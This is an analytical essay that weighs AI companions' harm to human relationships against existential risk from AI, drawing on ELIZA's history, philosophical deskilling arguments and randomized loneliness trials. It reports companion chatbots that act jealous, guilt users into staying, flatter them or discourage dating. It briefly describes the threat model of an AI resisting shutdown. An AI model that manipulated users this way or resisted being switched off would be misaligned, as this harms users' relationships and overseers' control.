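# AI companions' harm to human relationships, weighed against existential risk from AI

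## Two worries about AI and the claim that one should come first

Tens of millions of people talk to chatbots for company, and some writers fear that the habit weakens friendships, marriages and the skills needed to keep them. Other people worry that far more capable AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of humanity's future. The two worries call for different research and laws, and people disagree about which worry should come first.

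Lauren Kunze, who runs the chatbot company Pandorabots, argues for putting the worry about relationships first in her New York Times essay *The Sad and Dangerous Reality Behind ‘Her’* (November 2025). She writes that she and her colleagues now believe the "real existential threat" of generative AI is "a quiet atrophy of our ability to forge genuine human connection", rather than rogue superintelligence, meaning an AI system far cleverer than people that has escaped their control.

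Kunze's evidence comes from two decades of running chatbots. Users have sent more than 100 billion messages to the bots on her company's platform, and by her count at least a quarter of those were attempts to start a romantic or sexual exchange. The company banned pornographic use from the first day and never meant its chatbot Kuki to be anyone's girlfriend. Some users came back daily to act out rape and murder scenarios that lasted for hours. Age checks and timeouts failed to stop the most determined, many of them young teenagers. She also reports letters from people who credited Kuki with quelling suicidal thoughts or helping them through addiction.

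Running such a company gives Kunze knowledge that few critics have, but also a stake in the outcome. Pandorabots stopped marketing Kuki in 2024 and turned to AI that acts as "an adviser, not a friend", so the rules she wants would fall mostly on other firms. She wants governments to treat companion chatbots like gambling or tobacco, with warning labels, time limits, a minimum age of 18 and a duty on companies to prove their products safe. The message counts come from her own company, and she does not explain how the romantic messages were identified. More importantly, the counts measure what people ask of a chatbot, not whether those people then become worse at friendship or love.

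### From ELIZA to general assistants

People confided in computers long before computers could converse well. In *ELIZA* (1966), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a program that scanned a typed sentence for keywords, chose a template attached to the highest-ranking one, and combined parts of the sentence with a stock phrase. Given "I am very unhappy these days", it could match "I am", keep the rest, and ask how long the user had been very unhappy these days. It would have handled any other words after "I am" the same way, because it had no access to their meaning. When it found no keyword, it printed a generic remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

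Weizenbaum made ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist who turns patients' words back on them. He reasoned that a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes that the therapist understands and has a reason for asking.

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write ELIZA for months and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) collects his accounts of the episode, including his conclusion that very short exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Researchers use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to read understanding into a program's output, which the sociologist Sherry Turkle later described as people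 projecting their own complexity onto the machine. The secretary's story is a single anecdote from Weizenbaum, and the project's archive work gives some reason to treat his material with care, because the published sample conversation with a "young lady" exists in several versions and someone tidied it before publication.

Kunze retells the story and describes ELIZA as a program with a single trick, repeating the user's words as a question. Historians of the program think this understates what it was. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built it as a platform for studying how people interpret machines, and that the therapist was only a demonstration. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), introducing their book *Inventing ELIZA*, likewise call it a sophisticated platform. Shrager also disputes that its users were making some abnormal error. He argues that people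 constantly assign meaning to what they hear or read, and could not function otherwise. If he is right, people can become attached to a chatbot without any special weakness. Weizenbaum sketched experiments on the question but never ran them.

Later chatbots, such as Richard Wallace's ALICE and its descendant Kuki, also worked from written rules but had more material. Kuki has over a million replies, but because they are scripted, its developers could check nearly every one. Large language models instead learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. Their conversation is far more convincing, but nobody can vet it in advance.

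Replika is the best-studied product sold as a companion. Users name it, design its appearance and choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner; it remembers past conversations and takes voice calls. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Replika, launched in 2017, grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to over 30 million by August 2024. *Frictionless Love* (2026) lists Replika and Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, as services that offer emotionally responsive conversation. It also lists ChatGPT, although OpenAI markets it mainly as an assistant.

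ChatGPT belongs among AI companions. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 heavy users, half of them on ChatGPT and half on Replika, and interviewed 30. They found that some people used ChatGPT as a confidant and some used Replika as a writing assistant. Users of both liked that the chatbot was always available and always tolerant. Because the researchers recruited only people who spent more than three hours a week with a chatbot, the study shows that the uses overlap but not how common the overlap is. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought it back for a time and worked on making its successor warmer, which also suggests that people use ChatGPT for companionship.

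For these reasons, the most useful definition of an AI companion is any AI system that a person uses as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its maker built it for that. Companionship use means turning to a chatbot for company, intimacy or emotional support rather than to get a task done. Some researchers use other criteria. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examines only apps marketed for companionship, and *A Life of Its Own* (2026) distinguishes companions by their "relational purpose" and the settings that serve it.

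The choice of definition changes the size of the problem. In the survey behind *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8% of participants picked companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the chatbot freely. *Playing Games with My Heart* cites a 2025 global survey in which 70.5% of respondents had used AI for emotional support. A definition based on use includes all these people, which is its strength, but it also groups someone who once asked ChatGPT about a quarrel with someone who spends every evening with a Replika partner, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

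### The extinction statement

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a future in which people survive but never regain control over their own affairs. The usual fear about AI is that developers will build a system more capable than any human but fail to give it goals that people share, and that the system will resist being switched off because that would stop it from reaching its goals.

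The best-known expression of this fear is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published on 30 May 2023 with its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). According to the statement, reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...", such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta.

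The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism, so it is evidence of little more than what many experts were willing to sign. The word "alongside" puts extinction from AI level with pandemics and nuclear war, but the sentence doesn't rank it against anything else, including AI companions. In the same release, the center said it was crucial to address the harms that AI was already doing. Kunze ranks the two dangers, which the signatories did not do, so her essay conflicts with the statement less directly than it seems to.

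The commercial interests of the people raising these two worries don't help in choosing between them. Kunze sells chatbots, and several of the signatories sell the systems they warn about. Newspapers suggested at the time that these signatories wanted publicity or influence over regulation. OpenAI is connected to both worries, since its chief executive signed the statement and Kunze's essay attacks its plan to offer "erotica" to adults.

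### Three claims in one sentence

Kunze's sentence about the "real existential threat" runs together three claims:

1. AI companions harm human relationships.
2. That harm deserves attention and resources ahead of existential risk. This is the priority claim.
3. That harm is itself the existential risk.

The claim that AI companions harm relationships is causal, and "harm" can mean several things. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues distinguish some of them in *Affective AI Safety* (2026). A user may become attached to a system that has no needs and nothing to lose, and so bear all the burdens of the relationship alone. The chatbot may displace other people by providing time or help that the user would otherwise have got from them. Long use may also weaken social capacities, the learned abilities that relationships need, such as empathy, patience with disagreement and repair after a quarrel.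 A spouse or friend who has never used the chatbot may also be harmed. Ifländer and colleagues count all this as a safety problem even when the system is otherwise "aligned", meaning it pursues the goals it is supposed to. They hypothesize that social capacities are lost through habit, because a person who grows used to a partner who never causes friction "may" then find human beings harder to bear.

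The priority claim compares companions' harm to relationships with the risk of extinction from AI, so supporting it requires facts about both. Someone can believe that chatbots are wrecking marriages and still put extinction first, while a person who thinks the damage is modest can accept the priority claim, provided they consider extinction from AI extremely unlikely or impossible to prevent. Kunze says almost nothing about how likely or preventable extinction is. She also doesn't ask anyone to move money or effort away from work on extinction. She asks for regulation of companions, and someone who disagrees with her about superintelligence could support every measure she proposes.

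Calling the harm *the* existential risk changes what "existential" means. By the standard definition, a decline in people's ability to connect would qualify only if it were drastic and permanent. Kunze does not argue that it would be. She proposes laws to stop it and ends with the hero of the film *Her*, who loses his AI girlfriend and goes on to a new human relationship. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits is more open about the change of meaning. In Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, he calls the danger existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense" and grants that the species will survive. He uses the word for threats to what makes a life recognisably human. Such a loss is a serious concern, but it does not outrank extinction merely because both can be called existential.

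A defender could keep the standard meaning of "existential risk" and argue that the damage will compound until society can no longer recover. This much stronger claim would be a forecast about a whole civilisation over decades, and it would need the same sort of support as forecasts of an AI takeover. The defender could no longer make the usual objection that extinction risk is speculative while the harm from companions is immediate.

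### The positions people take

Some people argue that AI companions' harm to relationships should come first because it is already happening, while an existential catastrophe may never happen. Others argue that preventing extinction should come first because the end of humanity would be so great a loss that even a small chance of it outweighs the present harm to relationships. A third group wants work on both problems at once. Still others see the two as one problem, and regard dependence on companions as an early part of gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government.

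Some groups already work on both problems. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a general survey of AI's dangers, discusses companions. It lists emotional dependence and reported self-harm as risks, lists relief from loneliness and depression as possible benefits, and describes the risks as underexplored. It is less certain whether the public can attend to both problems. One may crowd out the other by drawing public or political attention away from it, an effect that the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested for by experiment.

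### What the evidence would have to show

The priority claim is true only if an extra hour or dollar spent on relationships does more good than the same amount spent on existential risk. No single kind of evidence is enough to establish this.

Philosophers would have to show by argument that human relationships contain something a chatbot cannot supply, and that people who rely on chatbots lose it. They could not use argument to determine how many people are affected.

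Experiments can test whether chatbots cause harm, because researchers randomly assign who uses one. To support the priority claim, researchers would have to find that chatbot use makes people worse company for one another and that the effect outlasts the study. They would also need to compare chatbot use with what people would have done instead, because an evening with a chatbot takes nothing away from a friendship if the user would have spent it watching television.

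Studies that follow people for months or years, and records of what they type, reflect ordinary life more closely. But lonely people seek out AI companions, so a study would have to show that users' relationships decline because of the chatbot and not because of the loneliness that led them to it.

A death or lawsuit involving an AI companion can show that severe harm is possible, and sometimes how it happened. Arguing that companions' harm to relationships should take priority also requires evidence of how often such harm occurs among tens of millions of users, and some reason to think the case involved damage to relationships rather than, say, bad advice in a crisis.

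The case for existential risk from AI rests mostly on theory and forecasts, since nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. The claim that harm from AI companions should come first requires showing either that the existential risk is low or that further work would barely change it. Doubt about the forecasts is not enough, because an uncertain risk can still be large.

Surveys can show which danger people fear more, but not which is greater. They can also show whether worrying about one makes people worry less about the other. If concern about extinction doesn't reduce concern about AI companions, the claim that one should come first has to rest on competition for money, researchers and legislators' time.

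## The argument that AI companions make people less human

Kunze's fear of a "quiet atrophy" condenses an argument that philosophers and psychologists have made at greater length. They disagree about which abilities are in danger and how people lose them, but most versions have roughly these steps:

1. Certain capacities, such as empathy and patience, are central to being human.
2. People acquire these capacities, and keep them, by practising on others who have needs of their own.
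3. AI companions remove the need for that practice, because they ask for nothing and are always available.
4. So the capacities fade in people who rely on AI companions.
5. Those people become less human, which is a serious loss even if they feel fine.

Steps 2 and 3 are factual claims that researchers could check. Steps 1 and 5 are evaluative, since no experiment could show which capacities matter most in a human life. Step 4 does not follow from steps 2 and 3 alone, because someone who no longer needs to practise may practise anyway. A man who talks to a Replika partner every evening may still spend his days with colleagues, children and a difficult neighbour, and that may be enough to keep him patient. A defender of the argument has to add that reliance on a chatbot reduces practice with people by enough to matter, or that habits formed with the chatbot carry over to people.

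"Less human" can reasonably mean that people lose an ability, that they keep it but stop using it, or that they change their idea of what a person is, for example by coming to believe that caring consists of saying caring things. It can't mean that people are worth less. A woman with advanced dementia may be unable to repair a quarrel she has forgotten, but she is no less human in any sense that affects how others should treat her.

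Some of these changes are worse than others because they are harder to reverse. Someone who has only stopped calling friends could start again tomorrow, but someone who has lost the skills of friendship might need years to relearn them. A changed idea of what a person is could be the hardest to reverse, because people who held it would not feel that anything was missing.

### Skills that fade without practice

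In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), the philosopher Shannon Vallor draws on the sociology of work to explain how people could lose moral skills, which they need to develop good judgement and character. Automation in the twentieth century devalued the practical knowledge of machinists and artisans, and Vallor suggests that newer technologies could do the same to moral skills. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, argues that people who delegate moral decisions get worse at making them because they lack practice. Graeff (2026), in *The AI Bargain*, compares this to drivers who follow GPS and lose the ability to find their way with a map.

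Vallor thinks technology could teach moral skills as well as erode them, just as factory automation also produced new skills in engineering and office work. She worries because market and cultural forces currently push technology toward eroding them. Her examples include social robots, and if she is right about them, the effect of AI companions will depend on what companies choose to build.

The media ethicist Charles Ess distinguishes deskilling from "no-skilling", in which people never get the chance to acquire a skill. A seventy-year-old widower who starts talking to a chatbot has a lifetime of practice with people that a ten-year-old lacks. Step 2 is most plausible for the child, since hardly anyone doubts that children learn social skills by interacting with people. It is much less clear whether adults lose empathy through disuse, as they lose a foreign language, or keep it, as they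 keep the ability to ride a bicycle. The comparison with GPS rests on the assumption that empathy fades as a language does.

In Scientific American, Nir Eisikovits applies the same reasoning to judgement. He writes that people constantly decide things like whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch, and that they will probably get worse at these decisions if they make fewer of them. He also fears that people will lose chance encounters, which recommendation algorithms make rarer, and student essays, which teachers use to train critical thinking.

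He doesn't mention AI companions in his essay, and only some of his examples fit the argument. Judgement is a skill that practice could plausibly maintain. But a lucky discovery in a bookshop is an experience, and people can lose it without getting worse at anything. Most people never decided who should get a loan, so a bank that automates lending takes that practice away from only a few employees.

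Eisikovits worries that human judgement will atrophy, and he dismisses AI catastrophe as science fiction because, he argues, AI can only execute specific tasks. That described AI in 2023, but agents can now plan and carry out long tasks. His worry about judgement doesn't depend on this claim, but he can no longer use it to rank atrophy above catastrophe.

A defender of chatbot romance can agree that skills need practice and still deny that habits formed with a chatbot spread to people. Most of us talk differently to a boss, a toddler and a cat, and seldom mix them up. Most people who love their dogs still look for human partners, and users might likewise come to see a chatbot as closer to a pet, or to a character a novelist has invented, than to a spouse.

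This is a good objection to step 4, but the comparison with pets is weaker than it looks, because pets don't discuss your day or act as a girlfriend, as a chatbot can. The more closely a chatbot's role resembles a human one, the more likely it seems that people will carry expectations from one to the other. Experiments can test whether they do.

### Loneliness as a reason to make an effort

In a July 2025 New Yorker essay, summarised by Pereira (2025) in *In the News*, the psychologist Paul Bloom writes that the pain of loneliness pushes people to text a friend, open a dating app, control their moods and take a real interest in others. If a chatbot stops the pain, people may lose the motive to make these efforts while still being capable of them. Some writers extend the worry from dating to falling birth rates, but that is a separate loss from people becoming less capable.

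In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), Bloom also says that friends force us to grow when they disagree with us or won't listen to every story we tell. He worries most about young people, who have the most growing to do and may get no pushback from a flattering chatbot.

His argument about loneliness works only if AI companions relieve it. If a chatbot makes its users lonelier, the added pain should push them harder towards other people. Critics sometimes claim both that chatbots numb loneliness and that they deepen it. Both can be true if an evening's conversation brings relief but a year of such evenings leads users to lose friends, though a study of a single conversation can't show what happens over a year.

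Relieving the pain of loneliness may also do some good. Loneliness helps people only if they can act on it, and someone who has been lonely for years may have given up because the thought of another rejection has become unbearable. Desperation also tends to put other people off. If a chatbot eases the loneliness, that person may find it easier to ask someone out, and easier to forgive a partner who is tired or distracted. Relief might therefore harm people who are mildly lonely and help those who are severely lonely. An average over all users could hide both effects.

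### Settling for pretend empathy

Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's attachments to computers at MIT for about forty years, focuses on what people come to expect of one another. She argues in *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that people who let chatbots act as friends, lovers and therapists begin to think that "pretend empathy is empathy enough", and then redefine care, solitude and intimacy in terms of what machines can do. In a short essay for *Heart & Soul*, a collection from Imagining the Digital Future at Elon University, she writes that both empathy and "our sense of what it means to be human" are at stake.

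Cooperman (2026), in a review also called *Artificial Intimacy*, retells two of Turkle's cases. An eight-year-old boy in Chicago uses the same phone to talk to ChatGPT and to his grandparents in China, and he thinks of them all as personalities he can reach by phone. A man asks his chatbot whether he is emotionally withholding, and trusts the answer because the chatbot has no emotions. The boy has a strange idea of what his grandmother is, and the man has started to treat a lack of human experience as a qualification for judging human feeling. Neither has necessarily lost an ability, and the boy may be very sweet to his grandmother.

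Turkle also predicts that children who grow up with such companions "won't develop the capacity for human reciprocity". This is a claim about no-skilling, and stories can't provide the kind of evidence it needs. She reports that teachers already see pupils who seem unable to put themselves in another child's place. The teachers may be describing the pupils accurately but mistaking the cause, since the same children grew up with smartphones and lived through school closures.

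Turkle's claims about deception are in tension. She holds that a program deceives people whenever it says "I". But in a 2024 talk described in the Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot*, she said that many people find pretend empathy fairly satisfying although they know it isn't authentic. People who know this have no false belief, at least when they stop to think about it. The harm would have to be that they settle for less than they should, which is a judgement about what people ought to want from each other.

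Much of the value of being listened to comes from putting one's own thoughts into words. Good listeners often say little, and people get something similar from keeping a diary, which understands nothing. A chatbot might therefore do some of what a listener does without understanding anything. This answers half of Turkle's complaint, but not the other half, which is that someone who confides only in a chatbot never has to listen in return, as they eventually would with a friend.

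### A map from product to harm

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, break down how AI companions might cause harm into steps that researchers could test. They draw a graph with three columns, in which each arrow between columns is a causal hypothesis. The left column lists eight causes, including commercial incentives and training chatbots to maximise the time people spend with them. The middle column lists traits of the companions, four of which the article discusses at length and fourteen briefly. The right column lists eleven harms, including death, loss of autonomy and worse human relationships.

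Knox and colleagues argue that companions can harm friendships through a trait they call "high attachment anxiety". A chatbot rewarded for engagement may learn to act hurt or jealous when the user mentions other people, and the user may see friends less often to avoid these scenes. This displacement would damage friendships even if the user's social capacities stayed intact. They cite Replika users whose chatbots asked them not to date anyone else, and an analysis that found popular companions often responded to goodbyes by guilting users or enticing them to keep talking.

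Other traits in the article bear directly on practice:

- A user who can reset a companion to an earlier state can erase a quarrel, and so never has to repair one.
- A sycophantic companion agrees with nearly everything, so the user may lose the ability to tolerate disagreement.
- An unconditionally amiable companion may correct the user's facts but never gets angry, so the user doesn't find out that bad behaviour has a price.
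- A companion that puts up with insults or subordination lets the user rehearse ways of treating a partner that few human beings would accept.

These give step 3 detail it needed, because each names a particular kind of practice and a feature that removes it. But they are still guesses. Knox and colleagues write that their discussion "will largely be speculative", and they included a trait if their team found it plausibly harmful, drawing on novels and films as well as real incidents. The number of arrows shows how many ways a companion might hurt someone but doesn't measure how often any of them happens.

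The graph also has no loops, because Knox and colleagues chose to pay little attention to feedback from effects to their causes. It therefore leaves out what may be the most worrying possibility for social capacities, a cycle in which a shy person avoids people and talks to a chatbot, gets out of practice, finds people harder still, and goes back to the chatbot. Such a cycle, if it exists, could make small effects grow over years. It could also run the other way if relief from loneliness makes people bolder.

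### What counts as harm

Knox and colleagues count someone as harmed by an AI companion if they are worse off overall than they would have been without it, or than they would have been with a more responsibly designed one. Suppose a lonely man's chatbot cheers him up but acts hurt whenever he goes out. He may be happier than he would be with no chatbot, but it still harms him under this definition, because a version that told him to enjoy his evening would have left him better off.

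This is a sensible standard for designers and regulators, because they can change the product. But it can't show that AI companions in general make people less human. A chatbot could do worse than a better-designed one and still leave its user more sociable than he would have been without it. Anyone who wants to discourage companion use altogether needs to compare using a chatbot with having no AI companion.

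A better chatbot might even give people practice in dealing with others, which is the moral upskilling that Vallor had in mind. Knox and colleagues describe voice agents that show promise in helping autistic adolescents practice conversation skills to use with other people. They also describe an experiment in which volunteers who offered peer support wrote more empathetic messages with AI help. They recommend that AI companions disagree gently and respond to abuse with a timeout.

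According to step 2, however, people need practice with others who have needs of their own, so a chatbot would have to behave as if it had needs. Turkle would call that a deception, and Knox and colleagues themselves warn against companions that act needy, fearful or hurt, because users then feel obliged to look after them. A companion can probably teach turn-taking or how to begin an awkward conversation without pretending to have needs, but it is harder to see how it could teach someone to give up a free evening for a friend.

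Knox and colleagues also consider a companion that offers healthier relationships than people can. Its users might be happier and have no complaints. The dispute would then be purely about values, and more data about loneliness wouldn't settle it. Bloom thinks that dealing with a real, conscious person is valuable in itself. Someone who shares that view will see a loss in a world of contented people who confide only in machines, but someone who thinks only well-being matters will not.

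### People who have nobody else

The no-companion comparison looks very different for people with no realistic human alternative. Bloom's own example is an eighty-year-old with dementia who repeats herself and whose family no longer visits. A chatbot would talk to her for hours. She can't learn anything useful from her loneliness because she can't act on it, and the chatbot isn't taking her away from anyone. Step 3 fails in her case because she had no practice for the chatbot to remove.

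The same reasoning may apply to younger people. In places where men far outnumber women, some men will never find a wife however hard they try. Other people have such severe social anxiety that without a chatbot they would spend the evening scrolling, drinking or staring at the wall. A loving marriage is the wrong comparison for these people's chatbots, because they were not going to have one.

This objection is convincing for the people it describes, but it is easy to apply too broadly. A sixteen-year-old may wrongly feel sure that nobody will ever like him. If he believes that a chatbot is all he can have, he may stop trying just when practice would help him most. Bloom can therefore welcome companions for the old and fear them for the young without contradicting himself.

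Whether someone has an alternative also depends on what other people do. A family may visit a grandmother less often once she has a chatbot, and a health service may hire fewer therapists. In her Harvard talk, Turkle said that major healthcare corporations were considering chatbot therapists as the first option for patients, partly because there aren't enough human ones. A shortage of people can be a good reason to offer a chatbot today, but not to stop looking for people. The objection therefore supports giving isolated users access to chatbots much more strongly than it supports leaving them with nothing else.

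### Which losses matter

Even if AI companions weaken some abilities, the loss might be harmless. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, an essay for The Atlantic, that anxiety about AI has moved "from apocalypse to atrophy". He takes the newer worry seriously, but he doesn't think people need to have every skill they depend on. In passages that Bownds (2025) reproduces in *The Age of De-Skilling*, Appiah says human ability lies in networks of people who supply what others lack. Making a pencil, for example, takes foresters, miners, chemists and others, and people are no less human for being unable to make one alone. The Cosmos Institute's *On the Noble Uses of AI* also calls some atrophy acceptable and sometimes beneficial.

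This challenges steps 1 and 5, and it works well against a careless list of precious human abilities, but less well against empathy or patience. I can rely on a miner for graphite because he can do the mining in my place, but nobody can be patient with my brother in my place, at least not without him noticing the difference. Friendship needs two people who can each do their part, so they can't rely on the division of labour that makes other deskilling harmless.

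*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) distinguishes "fundamental skills", which people should avoid losing to AI, from other skills. It contrasts using a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator with relying on a language model to choose whom to date. Social life involves both kinds of skill. Many people rely on a phone to remember birthdays, and their friendships seem to have survived. Anyone who argues that AI companions make people less human should specify which abilities are fundamental, like noticing that a friend is upset, and which are not, like remembering her birthday.

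### Earlier alarms

People have raised similar alarms before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful. Parents sued video game companies over violence, and Turkle herself argued in 2015 that phones were eroding conversation and empathy. If earlier generations kept predicting that new technology would ruin human character, and it didn't, that is some reason to doubt the newest prediction.

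How strong a reason this is depends on what happened in each case. The king may well have been right that people with books memorise less, but few people today regret the exchange. Knox and colleagues report that courts mostly rejected the claims about video games, but the companies won with arguments about foreseeability, free speech and the players' existing problems, so the verdicts don't show that games were harmless. For social media, experiments have partly supported the concerns. Knox and colleagues cite one in which people who left Facebook for four weeks reported greater well-being, and another in which limiting social media to thirty minutes a day for three weeks reduced loneliness and depression. The record is mixed, and none of these technologies conversed with people as AI companions do.

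Having survived earlier technologies should not reassure people much either. In the Elon University collection, the forecaster Paul Saffo observes that motors took away silence and electric light took away darkness, so gradually that people noticed only long afterwards. If AI companions lower what people expect of one another, users and their children could be entirely satisfied, so asking them whether they feel less human would reveal very little.

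## Experiments on chatbots, loneliness and social behaviour

People who have slowly come to expect less of one another may not notice the loss, but researchers can compare them with similar people whose habits developed differently. Random assignment is the most reliable way to do this. If a coin toss decides who uses a chatbot, the two groups start out alike on average in loneliness, temperament and everything else, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot.

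In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to abstain for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Participants answered questions about loneliness before they stopped using AI, four times during the study period, and again two weeks after it ended.

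Few of these people used ChatGPT mainly for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4%, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Even so, loneliness fell more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). The difference was −0.16 (p = 0.02) two weeks after the 14-day group could use AI again. The 14-day group also reported more in-person interactions (β = 0.18) and more social support (β = 0.10).

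### What an effect of −0.10 means

Here, β is the average change in loneliness in the 14-day group minus the average change in the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues expressed it in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores were spread at the start. A β of −0.10 therefore means that the longer break lowered loneliness by an extra tenth of a standard deviation, or one point on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10 points.

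This is a small effect. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who took the longer break would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the break had no effect.

If the longer break had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in a hundred (p = 0.03). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be twice the estimate or close to zero. The interval for the later figure of −0.16 is wider, roughly −0.30 to −0.03, because only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. The two intervals overlap too much to conclude that the benefit grew after people went back to AI.

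Other experiments report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by a standard deviation, which can be read in much the same way. Researchers conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. A small average effect can still matter when hundreds of millions of people use a product. It can also result from a large effect on a few people and none on the rest.

One reason to be cautious about Zhao's result is that participants knew which group they were in. People who give up AI for two weeks may expect to feel closer to their friends and answer accordingly. But the 14-day group did not report better mood or general well-being, which it probably would have if participants were simply giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

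More people also dropped out of the one-day group before the final survey (26%) than out of the 14-day group (14%), perhaps because they could earn a bonus of only $5.71, compared with $80. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they reweighted the data to account for this. They had planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the size of the one they found. Studies too small to reliably detect an effect tend to exaggerate it when they do find it, although measuring each person several times reduces this problem.

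### Why giving up a work tool could make people less lonely

A chatbot can displace the help that people give one another even if nobody treats it as a friend. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe doesn't ring his mother for hers, and so misses a conversation that would probably have covered other things too. Some participants in the 14-day group reported asking relatives for recipes, or brainstorming with colleagues, when they would normally have asked AI.

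Other results fit this explanation. The 14-day group had more social interactions each day (β = 0.15), and its working time did not change detectably, so people don't seem to have made time for others by working less. The evidence on time spent socialising is weaker. The average increase was not statistically significant (β = 0.13, p = 0.077), although the gap between the groups widened significantly over the two weeks.

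But displaced help probably did not explain the whole effect. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the 14-day group's written answers by theme, only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for something AI would otherwise have provided. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, and 42.3% described little or no change in social life. Giving up any absorbing website might free some time for friends. A third group that gave up YouTube, for example, would have helped separate the effect of losing AI from that of less screen time.

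The heaviest users also did not benefit more than the lightest, which is odd if each hour with a chatbot replaces an hour with other people. Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so removing it changes more of their day. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in ways unrelated to routines.

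If the displacement explanation is right, regulating companion apps would address only part of the problem. The age limits and warning labels that Kunze proposes for companion chatbots, for example, would not help an office worker who has stopped asking colleagues for advice.

The result is also some evidence that these users had not lost the ability to connect with people. They still had friends and colleagues, and they met more people within two weeks of giving up AI, which would have been difficult if their social skills had withered. Someone who has spent five years with a Replika partner may not have kept those relationships or skills.

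### Adding personal conversations to people's lives

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik describe the opposite experiment, run in France, with a result that points the same way. They asked a randomly chosen group to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The chatbot group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone.

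In *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, written for Fortune, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot group also spent less time in person with friends and family. Participants generally found the conversations pleasant, but the habit seems to have left people slightly worse off, though a trial this large can detect effects too small for any one person to notice.

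The increase in solitary dinners is important because people can count dinners more reliably than they can rate their loneliness, and because it is a direct sign of displacement. Fréget told Osmonbekov his guess was that an AI conversation might sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, making the user less inclined to go out or call somebody. The study's design can't confirm this. The control group had no daily task, so some of the harm could have come from dwelling on one's personal life every day, with or without a chatbot. A group that kept a diary would have helped settle this.

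*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial in this field, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They detected no significant effects of any assigned condition on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. The trial is often cited as evidence that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely, but its randomised part does not show this.

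Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day but could use it for as long as they liked. Those who used it most were lonelier, socialised less and showed more signs of dependence, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025). But they chose to use it heavily, and Fang told AI Frontiers that researchers still needed to find out whether loneliness increases use or use increases loneliness.

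The lack of differences between conditions isn't reassuring either, because every group used ChatGPT. If a few minutes a day made everyone a little lonelier, comparing voice with text would not reveal it. Fang said a future trial would benefit from a group without AI, and Fréget's trial later included one.

### Fifteen minutes with a kind chatbot

Some experiments have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of studies, most of them built around short conversations. The published version (2026) reports that in the experiment comparing a chatbot with other ways of spending the time, only talking to another person relieved loneliness as much as the chatbot did.

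They also tested which part of the conversation helped. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness. A helpful but unempathetic chatbot reduced it slightly, and one that was also warm and upbeat reduced it most, after a single 15-minute conversation. The useless chatbot's result shows that typing to a machine and then answering a questionnaire is not enough to make people report feeling better. In another study, people had 15-minute conversations every day for a week and again reported feeling less lonely. One participant said that "the responses I get are perfect, to be honest".

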